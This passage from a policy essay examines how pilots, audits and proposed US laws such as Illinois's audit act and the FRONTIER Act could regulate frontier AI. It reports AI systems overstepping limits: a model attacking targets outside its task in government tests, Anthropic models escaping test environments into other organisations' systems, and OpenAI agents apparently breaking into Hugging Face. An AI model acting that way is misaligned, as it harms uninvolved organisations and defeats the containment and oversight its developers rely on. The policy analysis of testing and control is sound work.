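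The numbers are worse for a rule that must cover every developer, including models that do not exist yet. If the regulator treats each developer as one trial and six of them have clean records, the upper bound is 39 per cent. (The shortcut of 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials.)

It takes far fewer trials to show that a danger exists than to rule it out. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). At the higher rate, ten independent runs would have a 97 per cent chance of showing at least one attack. A short pilot can therefore justify adding a duty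 much more easily than lifting one.

Testing has its own risks. The 300-customer limit on Tiller's test works because nobody else uses the product, but OpenAI's evaluation affected Hugging Face, which had not joined it. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A model that escapes from its test environment makes that distinction less clear. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set standards for containing the tests.

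### Six doublings in two years

Frontier models also change faster than most pilots can report results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. If time horizons double every four months, a one-hour horizon at the start of a two-year pilot would double six times, to 64 hours, by the end.

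The factor of 64 depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Estimate of the doubling time | Doublings in two years | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, all models since 2019) | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Four months | 6 | 64 times |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 8.2 | about 290 times |

The figures of 196 and 89 days come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its method, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. The newest models are hard to place on any of these trends because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. A model that can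 complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. But even on the slowest trend, a finding that a model was too weak to cause a particular harm could be out of date by the time the pilot ended.

Findings about procedures should last longer. A pilot could show whether auditors get the records they ask for, how long a developer takes to fix a fault, and whether two auditors examining the same model reach the same conclusion.

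A frontier AI pilot would still have to find out whether good procedures lead to safe models, because an auditor may receive every record on time and fail to notice that a model is dangerous. The FDA faced a similar difficulty in its precertification pilot.

### What the present arrangements could teach

Several arrangements already add duties, or promise to, and could serve as pilots. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Government testers can publish what they find. Britain's institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Those results could inform later rules,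 but they came too late for the public to use them to object to the release.

The White House accord, signed on 29 September, calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the reports. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* adds that the companies will meet regularly to set standards, and that the measures could eventually become law.

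At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This timetable is quick, but the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If one auditor counts attempted break-ins and another reads the company's policies, nobody can tell which company has better controls. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The signatories could make the accord far more useful as a pilot by agreeing on a few common tests and publishing the results.

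Two of the signatories had already gone further by promising to take in outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company can see how it trains and uses a model before release, unlike testers who receive only the finished model. But the company can end the arrangement, so evaluators who want to stay may hesitate to publish bad news. A contract would help if it guaranteed their right to publish and required the company to explain an early termination.

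Illinois has the only binding audit requirement among these arrangements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed by the governor on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's House passed it by 110 votes to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Building an audit profession first is sensible, because American cities often dropped new letters after successful trials when nobody had arranged to keep sending them. But if the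 length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Expiry or review date | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | No | None set in law | Some results |
| White House accord | No | Dates for first steps only | Not among its four layers |
| Evaluator pledges | No | Up to each company | Depends on the evaluators' terms |
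| Illinois act | Yes | Yearly audits and plan updates | Publication rules for audit results |

The entries for Illinois draw on LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). The act requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as California and New York do, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to MultiState, supporters of audits had wanted them in the California and New York laws too, but they were dropped from both.

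California has also considered ways to create a market for private assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and given the developer of a certified model a defence against some injury claims. Because certification would have been voluntary, the defence would have had to be strong enough to attract developers without depriving injured people of a fair claim. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register does not require developers to undergo audits, but it could help the public find out who is doing them and complain about bad ones.

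Comparing Illinois, which has audits, with California and New York, which do not, would not show whether audits work, because the same companies sell the same models in all three states. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to train a safer model just for Illinois. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging national standard in practice. Illinois's audits may therefore protect people in other states, but this also leaves researchers without a control group. They will have to compare developers' behaviour before and after 2028, or companies that fall under the law with those just below its threshold.

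### Proposals for a federal trial

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal AI bill. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though not how people use them. The audit requirement and the main limits on states would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast.

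The expiry date gives Congress a reason to look at the results and puts some pressure on developers. If Congress failed to act, developers would escape the audits but face a variety of state laws again. The lapse would work as a penalty default for companies that disliked the state laws more than the audits, because they would want a deal, but companies that preferred their chances with the states could stall.

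Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that trade unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. Their objection to the freeze has some merit. If task length doubles every four months, it would increase 512-fold in three years, and states could not have passed new rules on building models in that time. The draft would also have taken over Illinois's law before anyone had seen an audit under it. But the same companies operate in every state, so one national audit would avoid a lot of repeated work.

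Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess whether the largest developers control catastrophic risks well enough. The bill would also require a yearly compliance audit, but a developer could pass that audit by following a weak safety plan.

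The procedure would work as follows:

1. The verifier reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months, listing any weaknesses and how to correct them.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the verifier what it will do.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a copy with sensitive passages removed. It has to describe and justify what it removed.

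A senior Commerce official would review the requirements for developers' safety plans every year. The scheme comes close to the experimentalists' cycle, because several verifiers could try different methods under a common goal and the government would revise the rules. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the science because Congress would not fix a single method in law. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or the models it had approved proved inadequately controlled.

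The threat of losing a licence may be weaker than it sounds. A developer hires its own verifier and may prefer a lenient one. If disasters are rare, leniency can go unnoticed for a long time. A verifier that assessed four developers twice a year for five years would complete 40 assessments. Even if those assessments were independent and no disaster followed, the upper bound on the chance of a disaster per assessment would still be about 7 per cent. The bill would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. It includes other checks, such as conflict-of-interest rules, extra assessments on demand and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether verifiers are independent. The government could add a stronger check by having a second verifier repeat a random sample of assessments.

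The bill's thresholds are another weakness. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Commerce official may raise that figure but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it, even if a pilot showed that safety required a lower threshold.

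The U.S. House bill also defines control as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Verifiers can measure how often a model evades its controls, but people who agree on that rate may disagree about how much convenience is worth a small chance of many deaths. Researchers in California's abortion study faced the same problem on a smaller scale when they had to choose how large an increase in complications to accept.

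The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a trial licence for the developers themselves. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and a company could not put a model above the same computing threshold on the market without taking part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have to start testing within 90 days of enactment and produce a plan for a permanent system.

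A compulsory programme avoids relying on volunteers, and the plan would ensure that somebody turned the results into a proposal. Congress could still ignore that proposal, as it could ignore the reports under the SANDBOX Act. The programme would also give the department code, training data and the models themselves, so a leak could help the hostile governments that the bill is meant to guard against. The department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it. This would keep legislators in control but would probably delay the change.

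A true trial licence would let a developer release a model to a limited number of users, and then to everyone if it performed well. Refusing the wider release would be hard, because businesses might already have built products on the model, and they would complain much more forcefully than 40 hearing-aid technicians. The developer might also have replaced the model several times by then, so the licence would have to cover the developer or specify which changes needed a new trial. The strongest argument for such a licence is that regulators could refuse permission before anyone depended on the model. The licence would work only if regulators had the staff to test a model quickly and the authority to refuse a very large company.

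### Whether incidents matter more than pilots

Many people would expect a disaster to change the rules sooner than any pilot. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this because lawmakers had already begun working on rules for frontier models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

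The main ideas for regulation came earlier. Illinois's legislature passed its audit law on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The federal draft of 4 June already included regular audits and a duty to report serious incidents. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI's discovery, which left little time to base much of it on the attack.

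The attack had a clearer influence on later policy. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, cited it as an example of what the bill should prevent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would have a federal agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The White House accord specifically mentions models that enter other systems in unintended ways, and in October a new White House task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

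These are proposals, promises and instructions. An alarming incident did not overcome the opposition of people who could block a law, and none of the bills had become law by the beginning of December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package had reached the House floor. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". In October the Justice Department set up its own task force, whose jobs include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

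But less than five months had passed, and Congress rarely acts that fast. Sandboxes deserved the same patience when they were new. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

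The attack does not explain all of this. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. That question did not separate concern about rogue agents from concern about data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres. Some of them may have worried much less about the break-in than about their electricity bills.

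Pilots can also help after an incident, when politicians have a reason to act quickly and are likely to choose a rule that somebody has already drafted or tried. California's response to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, for example, built on a role that the state had already tested. Without such preparation, politicians may write rules that fit only the latest incident. Several proposals since July focus on agents that hack, while the FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical and biological weapons, which were not part of the attack.

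The timing of the next law will provide some evidence about the two explanations. If Congress requires audits in 2027, the results of Illinois's audits cannot be the reason, because the first will not take place until 2028. If Congress acts in 2029 and gives auditors powers that Illinois's auditors had complained of lacking, their experience will have shaped the rule, even if another incident was the reason it passed.
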